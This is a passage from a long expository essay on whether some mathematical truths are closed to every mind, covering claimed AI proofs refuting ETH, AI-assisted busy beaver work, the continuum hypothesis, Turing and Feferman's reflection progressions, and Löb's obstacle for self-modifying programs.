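The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. So for any ε > 0, the exponent is eventually smaller than εn, which contradicts ETH.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods using a puzzle with three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. The aim is to count the settings that obey both rules, and the answer is 5. We can't treat the rules separately because they share switch 2. The method adds a dial T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 and T times switch 3. The count becomes a formula in T, here 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the puzzle splits into two smaller ones with 3 and 1 solutions, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3.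 That value and the slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the count of 5 at T = 0. In large puzzles the formula is a more complicated polynomial, and most of the difficulty is in making the puzzle split at enough settings of the dial.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model found the proof on 16 October and verified it in Lean the next day. The running time in the Lean proof is slightly slower than the one in the paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but still fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, although Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the company used AI models rather than a mechanical check to compare the Lean proof with the printed one.

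Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are organising an independent review. They had given no verdict by 28 November, and Novaknown found no person who had confirmed either proof. One volunteer had read both companies' formal statements but had not compared them with the papers. Another, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks extending the results from the theoretical computer model used in Lean to a more ordinary one. Some of the connecting steps were still in prose, and Toledo noted that no theorem can show that the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook one.

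Given this evidence, ETH is very likely false. Lean checked the reasoning, so the main risk is an error in the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof. Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as refuted and recommend replacing it with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. They prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker version of ETH, and that many results that depended on ETH still hold with slightly different exponents.

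The disproof would not show that P = NP, because the new algorithms are nowhere near polynomial time:

| Claim about 3-SAT with n switches | Running time |
|---|---|
| ETH: for some ε > 0, no algorithm is this fast | $2^{\varepsilon n}$ |
| The new algorithms | $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis: for every ε > 0, no algorithm is this fast | $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ |
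| P = NP: for some fixed c, an algorithm is this fast | $n^c$, which equals $2^{c \log n}$ |

If n = $2^{100}$, logarithms are to base 2, and we ignore the constant and the log log n, the exponent for the new algorithms is a tenth of n, or more than $10^{29}$. An algorithm that took n³ steps would have an exponent of 300.

The new algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to find proofs in practice either. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant hidden by the O notation. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant is 3, the general method beats trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about $10^{126}$ switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) similarly estimates that algorithms of the type Anthropic uses gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

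In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also claimed to have proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, though this would not settle P versus NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson responded that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

### How learned judgment narrows a search

A sceptic could say that machines only search, while mathematicians see what to do. Blind search doesn't get far. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 30 options at each, there are about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ possible sequences, so a program has to ignore nearly all of them.

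Moravec described a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry. The program could draw diagrams as sets of coordinates. Before trying to prove a statement, it checked the statement by measuring a typical diagram, and gave up if the statement didn't hold there. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths look unequal, but the diagrams still made the program much more powerful. Moravec thought that human intuition has similar strengths and weaknesses.

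Gelernter built this test into the program by hand. In newer systems, a neural network trains on earlier proofs until it can suggest promising next steps and estimate whether a goal is provable. The search tries the most promising steps first, and the system can also learn from any proof it finds that Lean accepts. If the network always ranks the right step among its best two, the search for a 20-step proof has about a million sequences to check instead of $3.5 \times 10^{29}$. If it does so only 90 per cent of the time, a search limited to the best two steps includes the right sequence in about 12 per cent of cases, so the program also has to keep some less promising steps in reserve.

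Learned judgment had already proved effective in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned which moves to consider by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, which examined about 60 million. A strong human player also considers only a few moves, and a mathematician's hunches similarly narrow down what to try in a proof. So a machine's use of search doesn't show that it lacks insight.

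It is less clear whether learned judgment can lead to fundamentally new ideas. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that experts had believed by using existing tools in an area where they seem to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. This might mean that AI has not yet been tested on the really hard ones. It also means that human mathematicians leave many provable theorems unproved, even ones within reach of their own methods.

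Gödel's exception for the choice of axioms still applies. A network can learn from millions of proofs, but it has few examples of choosing axioms to learn from because mathematicians rarely adopt new ones.

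## The view that some truths are closed to every mind

On this view, a superintelligence could be far better than people at finding proofs and get closer to the limits they share, but it could never pass them. The argument assumes that people and superintelligences can do only what a program could do, and that they never end up asserting a falsehood. Like any sound formal system, such a reasoner can determine only finitely many values of BB(n), even if it keeps choosing new axioms. Bringsjord expected people to go on finding values forever, but only because he thinks they are not programs.

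One reasoner might get stuck after BB(9) and another after BB(12), so the busy beaver function roughly measures how far any mathematician, human or artificial, can go. *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) uses it to sort conjectures. Aaronson has written that the first hundred values probably encode a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth. For example, a 25-state machine is now enough to test Goldbach's conjecture. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), lists a preprint by Joseph Shunia with a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false.

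### The five known values

| States | BB(n) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Radó |
| 2 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge collaboration |

Experts have been too pessimistic about this list before. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed entirely hopeless, and Brady, who solved it, predicted in 1990 that no one would ever prove the five-state value. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning five-state machine in 1989. The hard part of the proof was showing that any five-state machine that runs longer than theirs never halts.

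*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the collaboration did this. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. Leaving out such duplicates reduces the number to 181,385,789. The collaborators then wrote deciders, programs that try to prove that a machine halts or that it doesn't. Most of the deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one and no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. If one exists, the machine runs forever.

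None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

In 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, put the whole argument into Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof checker similar to Lean. Coq checked the deciders and confirmed that the list of machines was complete. Brady's four-state proof had depended partly on his reading of long printouts, and he reported that he had settled the last machines "to the author's satisfaction". In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, except for two machines. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), proofs for those two were completed by the end of the month, so two proof checkers have now accepted the result.

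### Six states

Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower bound comes from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025, nine days after setting the previous record. Let A be a tower of about eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below, and let B be a tower of A 10s. BB(6) is larger than a tower of B 10s.

No computer could run that machine to the end. Its discoverer proved that it halts by finding rules that each summarise an enormous number of steps. The greater obstacle is machines that seem to run forever for no reason that anyone can prove. The best known is Antihydra. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact rules for it, which come to this. Antihydra in effect keeps two counters, a and b, which start at 0 and 4:

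- If b is even, add 2 to a and replace b with 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a and replace b with (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, halt.

The counters go from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). If even and odd values of b came up like heads and tails, a would rise by half a unit per step on average. After seven steps a is 11, and from there the chance of ever halting would be about 1 in 320. But the values of b are not random, and no one has proved that a long run of odd values will never bring a back to 0.

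Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can decide, for every rule in a broad class of similar rules, whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. His result does not show that Antihydra itself is undecidable, because a proof might use something special about its rules.

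AI systems have helped to settle other six-state machines. On 3 July 2026, mxdys settled one in Rocq with the help of a language model. The number of open machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 1,314 at the start of February (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026) to 608 on 30 October (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). Between 8 and 30 September it fell from 964 to 797, and according to BusyBeaverWiki the increasing use of AI solvers was a large factor. The wiki describes AI assistance, automatic solutions and automatic translations into formal proofs, but does not give the number of machines that AI systems settled by themselves.

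Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that watches a machine run, guesses rules for its behaviour and proves them in Lean. It found exact rules for eleven open machines that had no published analysis. Each machine halts if and only if applying certain Collatz-like rules leads to a particular configuration. The system did not determine whether any of the eleven halts, but it gave a clear statement of the problem to be solved for each. These problems might be as hard as Antihydra.

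### Where set theory gets stuck

We can also approach the limit from the other side, by building a machine that ZFC cannot settle. The usual design is the machine from the earlier discussion of Gödel's second theorem, which searches for a contradiction. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built one of the first machines beyond ZFC's reach. Theirs used a different statement, and it relied on a result by Friedman that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records how much smaller such machines have become:

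| Date | States | Discoverer | AI systems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour | |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade | |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid | |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira | ChatGPT; Claude for the formal proof |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT; GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
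| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

The first value that ZFC cannot prove is somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20). After the new six-state record, he wrote in a comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate of where unprovability begins.

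The 215-state machine's behavior is not closed to every mind. Most mathematicians are confident that ZFC is consistent, and so that the machine never halts. They can also prove both claims by adding to ZFC a large cardinal axiom, which states that there are infinite sets far larger than any that ZFC can prove to exist. But for each stronger system, there is another machine whose behavior that system cannot settle. Matthew House built one with 493 states for ZFC plus an axiom about "subtle" cardinals. Whether any truth is closed to every mind therefore depends on whether reasoners can keep finding good new axioms.

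Nobody will prove that "machine M never halts" is such a truth for any particular M. Suppose someone proved, by an acceptable method, that no acceptable method could show whether M halts. If M did halt, running it would show this. So M never halts, and we have shown this by an acceptable method, which contradicts the supposed proof. Gödel's disjunction is consistent with this, since it doesn't identify any particular statement as absolutely undecidable.

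The logician Per Martin-Löf proved more generally that, in constructive mathematics, we can never know that a statement can be neither proved nor refuted. Refuting a statement there means giving a method for turning any proof of it into a contradiction, so showing that nobody could ever prove the statement already refutes it. The result doesn't guarantee that anyone will settle a given statement. It is the subject of one paper in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020).

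### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is a harder case, because we can't say what would count as running it. It concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor proved that you can't do this with the whole numbers and the real numbers (all the points on a line). Given any list of infinite decimals, you can write a new one that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so the list is incomplete. The continuum hypothesis, which Cantor proposed in 1878, is that there is no size in between, so you can pair off any infinite set of real numbers either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers.

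If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute it. He considered only the sets that one can define, stage by stage, from sets already obtained. These sets satisfy every axiom of ZFC, and the continuum hypothesis is true among them.

Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. He started with a small model of ZFC, meaning a collection of sets in which all the axioms hold, and added a huge number of real numbers to it. These additions could have broken an axiom or made two different infinite sizes equal. To prevent this, Cohen chose the new numbers so that everything true of them followed from finitely many of their digits together with facts about the old model. The enlarged model has so many real numbers that some sets are larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

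Anyone who trusts a system can see that its Gödel sentence is true, but the proofs by Gödel and Cohen don't indicate whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

### Could a new axiom settle it?

In a 1947 article, Gödel urged mathematicians to look for new axioms and suggested two ways to justify one. It might follow from a better understanding of what a set is, or it might have so many useful and checkable consequences that mathematicians should accept it for the same reasons physicists accept a well-established theory.

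His programme has had one great success. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin proved that large cardinal axioms settle a family of questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. The axioms imply, for example, that any set built from simple ones by repeatedly taking shadows and complements has a well-defined length. But Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay had already shown in 1967 that large cardinal axioms of the usual kinds do not settle the continuum hypothesis, because Cohen's method still works when they are true.

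Woodin has argued for both answers, first claiming around 2000 that the hypothesis is false and that there is exactly one size in between. He later turned to an axiom called V = Ultimate L, under which the hypothesis is true. This axiom says roughly that the universe of sets is as orderly as Gödel's definable sets but still has room for large cardinals. Part of the case for it depends on unproved conjectures. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler strengthened the opposite case by proving that one well-known axiom implies another that Woodin had proposed. The two axioms had looked like rivals, and both imply that there is exactly one size in between.

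In a 2006 paper on absolute undecidability, Koellner argued that mathematicians might yet have reasonable ways to settle the hypothesis, and he found no convincing case that any particular statement is absolutely undecidable. He is right that failure so far proves little, as Brady's prediction shows. But Woodin's change of mind suggests that even an expert with a strong argument for an axiom may later prefer its rival.

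Joel David Hamkins argues that the search for a new axiom to settle the continuum hypothesis is a mistake. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), he holds that there are many equally real universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. In his view, what mathematicians know about how its truth varies across these universes is the answer. He thinks no new axiom could settle the hypothesis by being obviously true, because set theorists have worked for decades in universes where it holds and in others where it fails, and both feel like proper mathematics. If an axiom implied one answer, they would know from experience of good universes where the axiom is false.

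This is a good objection to an axiom that is supposed to be self-evident. It works less well against Gödel's second kind of justification, since physicists also know of consistent universes in which their theories are false. If Hamkins is right, though, the continuum hypothesis is not a truth closed to every mind, because it has no single truth value. This reply is much less attractive for Antihydra, which either halts after some finite number of steps or doesn't.

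### What greater intelligence could add

A superintelligence would be better than people at discovering that a proposed axiom is false. In the late 1960s Reinhardt, whose system EAT was discussed earlier, proposed an axiom about extremely large sets, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC. A faster reasoner might have found the contradiction in an afternoon. A superintelligence could also propose many more axioms, work out far more of their consequences and find unexpected links between them, as Asperó and Schindler did.

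Some axioms can also be tested more directly. A large cardinal axiom implies that certain machines never halt, including one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC. If any of those machines halted, the axiom would be false. A superintelligence could run many such tests, but passing them would never prove an axiom true.

No computation could ever count against the continuum hypothesis, or against its denial, without also counting against ZFC itself. Gödel's and Cohen's constructions leave the whole numbers as they were, so adding either one to ZFC makes no difference to which machines it can prove never halt. BusyBeaverWiki notes that the same is true of adding the axiom of choice to set theory. A superintelligence would have to judge by how well the rival theories explain and unify mathematics. It might do this much better than we can, but if two theories were equally good, being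 more intelligent would not help it choose. It could also decide the question either way without learning anything new about Antihydra.

### Deutsch's and McGinn's claims

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could understand anything a superintelligence could. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any mind can. He thinks a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation, just as a simple computer can run any program given enough time and memory. On this view, a superintelligence could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to add to our own. Deutsch accepts that some mathematical statements are undecidable, but he holds that this limit applies to every mind, because a proof is a physical process and the laws of physics are the same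 for all.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some truths are closed to people. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to ideas that people find easy, and McGinn sees no reason why people should be the first animals without such gaps. He thinks we are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, because we are acquainted with consciousness only by looking inward and with the brain only through our senses. An idea that is closed to us might be open to a mind with a different structure, so McGinn's claim leaves room for a superintelligence to understand truths that people cannot.

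Deutsch's comparison with computers does not establish his conclusion. Given enough time, a person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a superintelligent program, but they might not understand the result, because following instructions requires no insight. Universality in computing means being able to produce the same outputs as any other computer, and Deutsch's conclusion also requires explaining to be universal in the same way.

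McGinn's comparison with monkeys is weak too. Monkeys cannot ask what a prime number is, whereas people can state the problems they fail to solve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly objected that language gives people an open-ended ability which other animals lack. McGinn's argument also seems less likely to apply to mathematics than to any other subject. We get the idea of a 24-dimensional space by defining it, not by looking at one. If a superintelligence wrote a proof in ZFC, it would have to define its new concepts in terms of sets and membership, which we already understand.

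### A proof from a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence gives us a proof that Antihydra never halts, and Lean accepts it. Deutsch and McGinn can both accept that the proof is correct, but they disagree about whether we could come to understand why it works. If Deutsch is right, people could learn the main idea and use it themselves, given enough time and good enough explanations. McGinn's view leaves open the possibility that no human will ever grasp that idea, even though we can check every line of the proof.

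If people studied a ten-page proof for decades and nobody could use its idea on a similar machine without help, while other AI systems did so easily, that would be strong evidence for McGinn. A very long proof would not be a good test, because Deutsch could blame memory if people couldn't follow a million pages. Even with the short proof, he could say people needed more time, which makes his claim hard to refute and McGinn's hard to confirm.

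The evidence from busy beaver research so far only slightly favours Deutsch, and none of it is about a mind far beyond ours. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper as a readable version of the Coq proof. It describes the methods that settle all 181,385,789 machines, although no one could read a separate argument for each. Dos Santos and colleagues used ordinary notation to write out the rules their AI had found, and these look much like the rules for Antihydra. But they didn't check by hand several of the AI's proofs about machines that others had already studied. They also gave their system more credit for more compressed rules, so it is not surprising that people could read them.

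Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could make a large practical difference. A proof might use a definition that depends on ten thousand earlier ones. A machine could hold all of them in memory, but a person might need several lifetimes to learn them. People would then be able to understand the proof in principle, but wouldn't live long enough to do so.

A proof that relied on a new axiom would raise a further difficulty, because the superintelligence might find the axiom obvious when we see no reason to believe it. Deutsch would expect it to be able to explain its reasons, while on McGinn's view we might be unable to follow them. We could still have some grounds for trusting the axiom. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, quotes Gödel's 1972 remark to Wang that a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist,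 and that people might even discover it by experience, without ever being able to prove that it yields only correct theorems. If such a machine proposed an axiom, we could check the axiom's consequences against everything we can calculate or prove ourselves, and accept it as long as none turned out to be false.

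## Whether a reasoner can prove more by rewriting itself

A machine that could propose new axioms could also adopt them, and so become a stronger reasoner. By the earlier argument about programs that write programs, the whole series of rewrites would still amount to one program, so there would always be truths it could not prove. But it might prove far more than it could at the start. How much more depends on where the new axioms come from and what reason the machine has to trust them.

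### Adding consistency again and again

Start with a sound system T₀, such as Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second theorem, T₀ cannot prove its own consistency. If you add Cons(T₀) as an axiom, you get a stronger system, T₁. The new axiom is true, so T₁ is also sound, and you can repeat the step:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Cons}(T_n)$$

A program can do this any number of times. It can also combine all these systems into one, $T_\omega$, which has every axiom of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Adding the consistency statement of $T_\omega$ gives $T_{\omega+1}$, and the process continues through the ordinals that appeared in the proof of Goodstein's theorem. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether every problem could be solved at some stage of such a process.

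He warned in a footnote that the situation is more complicated than this sketch suggests. To write Cons($T_\omega$) as a single sentence, you need a finite description of infinitely many axioms, such as a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and the meaning of the consistency statement depends on which program you use.

Turing's main result covers statements of the form "every number has property R", where R can be checked by calculation. Gödel sentences have this form. For every true statement of this kind, there is a way to describe stage ω so that $T_{\omega+1}$ proves it. For example, some version of $T_{\omega+1}$ proves Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, and some version proves that Antihydra never halts if that is true.

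### Why the right path is no help

A simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows the catch. Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while it searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. The listed system, P*, has exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic if the conjecture is true. Cons(P*), the statement that P* is consistent, implies the conjecture, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. So a reasoner that adds Cons(P*) to Peano arithmetic can prove the conjecture in a few lines. But nobody has good reason to add Cons(P*) without already knowing that the conjecture is true.

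Turing's proof uses the same trick at stage ω. His program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, for as long as every number it has checked has property R. If it finds a number without R, it lists $T_{\omega+1}$ from then on, although $T_{\omega+1}$ is supposed to come after $T_\omega$. (There is a standard technique for writing programs that refer to themselves in this way.) The proof then goes as follows:

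1. Suppose that some number lacks R. Then $T_\omega$ includes everything in $T_{\omega+1}$, including the axiom Cons($T_\omega$).
2. $T_\omega$ therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.
3. $T_{\omega+1}$ can prove steps 1 and 2, and it has the axiom that $T_\omega$ is consistent. So it proves that every number has R.

The infinitely many earlier consistency axioms play no part in this. Stage ω matters only because it is the first that requires a program to list the earlier stages, and so the first at which Turing could use an unusual list. If some number lacked R, his program would produce an inconsistent system, so you would have to know that the statement was true before you could trust the system that proves it.

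### Feferman's theorem

Turing hoped to prove a similar result for statements of the form "for every number there is another number such that…". One example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's method cannot prove some true statements of this form.

Turing had used a kind of reflection principle, an added axiom saying, in effect, that what a given formal system proves is true. Local reflection for a system T adds the axiom "if T proves P, then P" for each statement P. However often you repeat it, local reflection never gets beyond T*, the system that consists of T₀ and every truth of the simpler form "every number has property R". This is because T* contains the reflection axioms for any system T whose theorems it includes. If T does not prove P, then "T does not prove P" is one of the truths in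 T*, and the axiom holds trivially. If T does prove P, then T* has P too, and the axiom follows. T* does not contain every truth of the twin-prime kind, so repeated local reflection cannot prove them all.

Uniform reflection adds a slightly stronger axiom for each property P: "for every number n, if T proves P(n), then P(n)." Feferman proved that if you start from Peano arithmetic and keep adding these axioms, every truth of arithmetic becomes provable along some path before stage $\omega^{\omega^{\omega+1}}$.

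Again, someone who doesn't already know the answer cannot choose the path. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler proof that makes this clear. For any statement φ, the proof constructs a program that orders numbers, and the order has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along the order produces a proof of φ. But to know that the order is suitable, you have to know that it has no infinite descending sequence, which is as hard as knowing φ.

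They also calculate how long the paths must be. A length of ω + 1 is enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", but ω is too short for some true statements of the shorter form "for every x there is a y…". They regard Feferman's theorem as essentially negative because it defeats the hope of measuring a theorem's difficulty by counting the stages before it appears. With cleverly chosen descriptions of the ordinals, even the hardest truths appear early, so the count is informative only for natural descriptions.

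Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that other paths repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that a program can describe and still miss some truths of the form "every number has property R". The logician Torkel Franzén pointed this out in a mailing-list discussion, *Consistency of formal systems*. A follow-up message, *Progressions of theories*, adds that this negative result does not depend on how the axioms are written, whereas the positive theorems need convoluted definitions. Feferman agreed with Penrose that no algorithm fixed in advance can carry the process through all the ordinals that programs can describe.

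A self-improving program could become steadily stronger by following one fixed, natural path, though it would still have a Gödel sentence. It could instead guess at cleverer paths, but it would risk becoming inconsistent.

### Good and Lucas on naming ordinals

Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, used these progressions against Lucas. *Human and Machine Logic* (1967) describes a game of one-upmanship between a person and a computer. The person can always write down the Gödel sentence of the computer's system, but so can a second computer. One program can also print the Gödel sentences of the first system, the second and so on. The person then has to move to stage ω, but a program can do that too.

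Good concluded that Lucas's case had to rest on transfinite counting, the naming of larger and larger ordinals, because Gödel's theorem alone gives people no advantage. He believed that a program, if well enough written, could count as far as any person could. If Lucas described how to improve a program, someone could program that improvement, and without a description he had no case. In 1969 Good returned to this point in a note titled *Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring*.

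Lucas answered the 1967 article in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*. He agreed that a game of one-upmanship would end in a draw, since each side can always outdo the other. But in the game he had proposed in 1961, he only had to show that people differ from any machine that is supposed to match them, not that they are better.

This reply assumes that a person can prove more than whichever machine the mechanist names. If the machine already follows some path through the ordinals, the person has to find a larger ordinal and recognise that its description is good, and there is no general method for doing this. People may be able to recognise good descriptions in a way that no program could, but Lucas can't assume this because it is what he was trying to prove.

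In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis read Lucas as defending a new rule of inference. The rule takes all the sentences that a given machine prints as premises and concludes that they are consistent. It never leads from truths to a falsehood, because true sentences cannot contradict each other. Lewis used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from the Peano axioms by this rule and ordinary logic.

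No machine prints exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, Lucas arithmetic's rule would add the statement that these theorems are consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem they would be inconsistent. So if Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. But some proofs in Lucas arithmetic are infinitely long, so nobody could write them out. A general method for checking even the finite proofs would have to determine whether a given machine prints exactly a given set of sentences, so it could also solve the halting problem. Lewis agreed that Lucas can go beyond Peano arithmetic, but saw no reason to think he could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. Without that ability, Lucas might still be a machine.

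### Löb's theorem

A program that is about to replace itself might first try to prove that everything its successor proves will be true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes this very difficult. For any system T that contains Peano arithmetic:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner P \urcorner) \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

So T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. As Pakhomov and colleagues note, Löb's theorem is really a restatement of Gödel's second theorem. Here is the derivation:

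1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Let U be T with the denial of P as an extra axiom.
2. In U, P is false, so U proves that T does not prove P.
3. If U were inconsistent, T would prove P, because a contradiction from the denial of P is a proof of P. By step 2, U can therefore prove its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent, so T proves P.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for a program that builds successors. Their program takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is good, meaning that it serves the program's goal. Suppose it considers building a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't foresee what the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need one. So before building the successor,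 it has to prove, for every action b, that if T proves b is good, then b is good. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove to be good.

Even if the successor is perfectly reliable, the program can't prove this in T, though people who trust T can see that the successor's proofs will be correct. A program that never plans to rewrite itself has a similar problem if it tries to approve its own future actions.

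### Ways round the obstacle

The program could give its successor weaker axioms. Suppose S₀ is Peano arithmetic, S₁ is S₀ with uniform reflection for S₀, and so on up to S₅. A program that uses S₅ can prove that everything S₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses S₄. The next successor would have to use S₃. After five replacements the program uses only Peano arithmetic, and each version can prove less than the one before.

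Benja Fallenstein found a way for every version of a self-rewriting program to keep the same axioms. The axioms include an unspecified number κ and the principle that if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A program acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. If its successor follows this rule, the program can conclude that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one safe step, which brings the total to the κ steps the rule requires. These axioms are true whatever κ is, as long as Peano arithmetic is sound.

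This method works for goals that consist of avoiding accidents one step at a time. It doesn't work for a goal such as eventually settling Goldbach's conjecture, because each version could leave the work to the next forever.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced certainty with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their procedure assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it as more theorems are proved. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The central requirement is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a program can meet this requirement.

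Such a program comes to trust its own reasoning in several ways. On day n, it can give a probability close to 1 to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in $10^n$ symbols or fewer. Its probability for Cons(PA), the statement that there is no such proof of any length, settles strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that statement. The program also learns to trust its future probabilities. If it assumes it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it already gives that statement about 90 per cent or more.

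Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the program never treats its future beliefs as certain to be right. But most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the procedure is far too slow to run on real problems. The guarantees also cover only the program's beliefs, so they don't show that a rewritten version would act safely.

### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

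Sergei Artemov argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem but denies that the formula Cons(PA) is the right way to express consistency.

Peano arithmetic can prove, for each number n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Cons(PA) combines these facts into one sentence that begins "for every x". Artemov points out that the axioms also hold in unintended models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models Cons(PA) is false, because an extra number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No real proof has such a code, so he thinks Cons(PA) is stronger than what Hilbert meant by consistency, which concerned only actual, finite proofs.

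Instead, Artemov gives a recipe that takes any derivation D in Peano arithmetic and produces a proof that D does not end in 0 = 1:

1. Find a limit on how complicated the formulas in D are.
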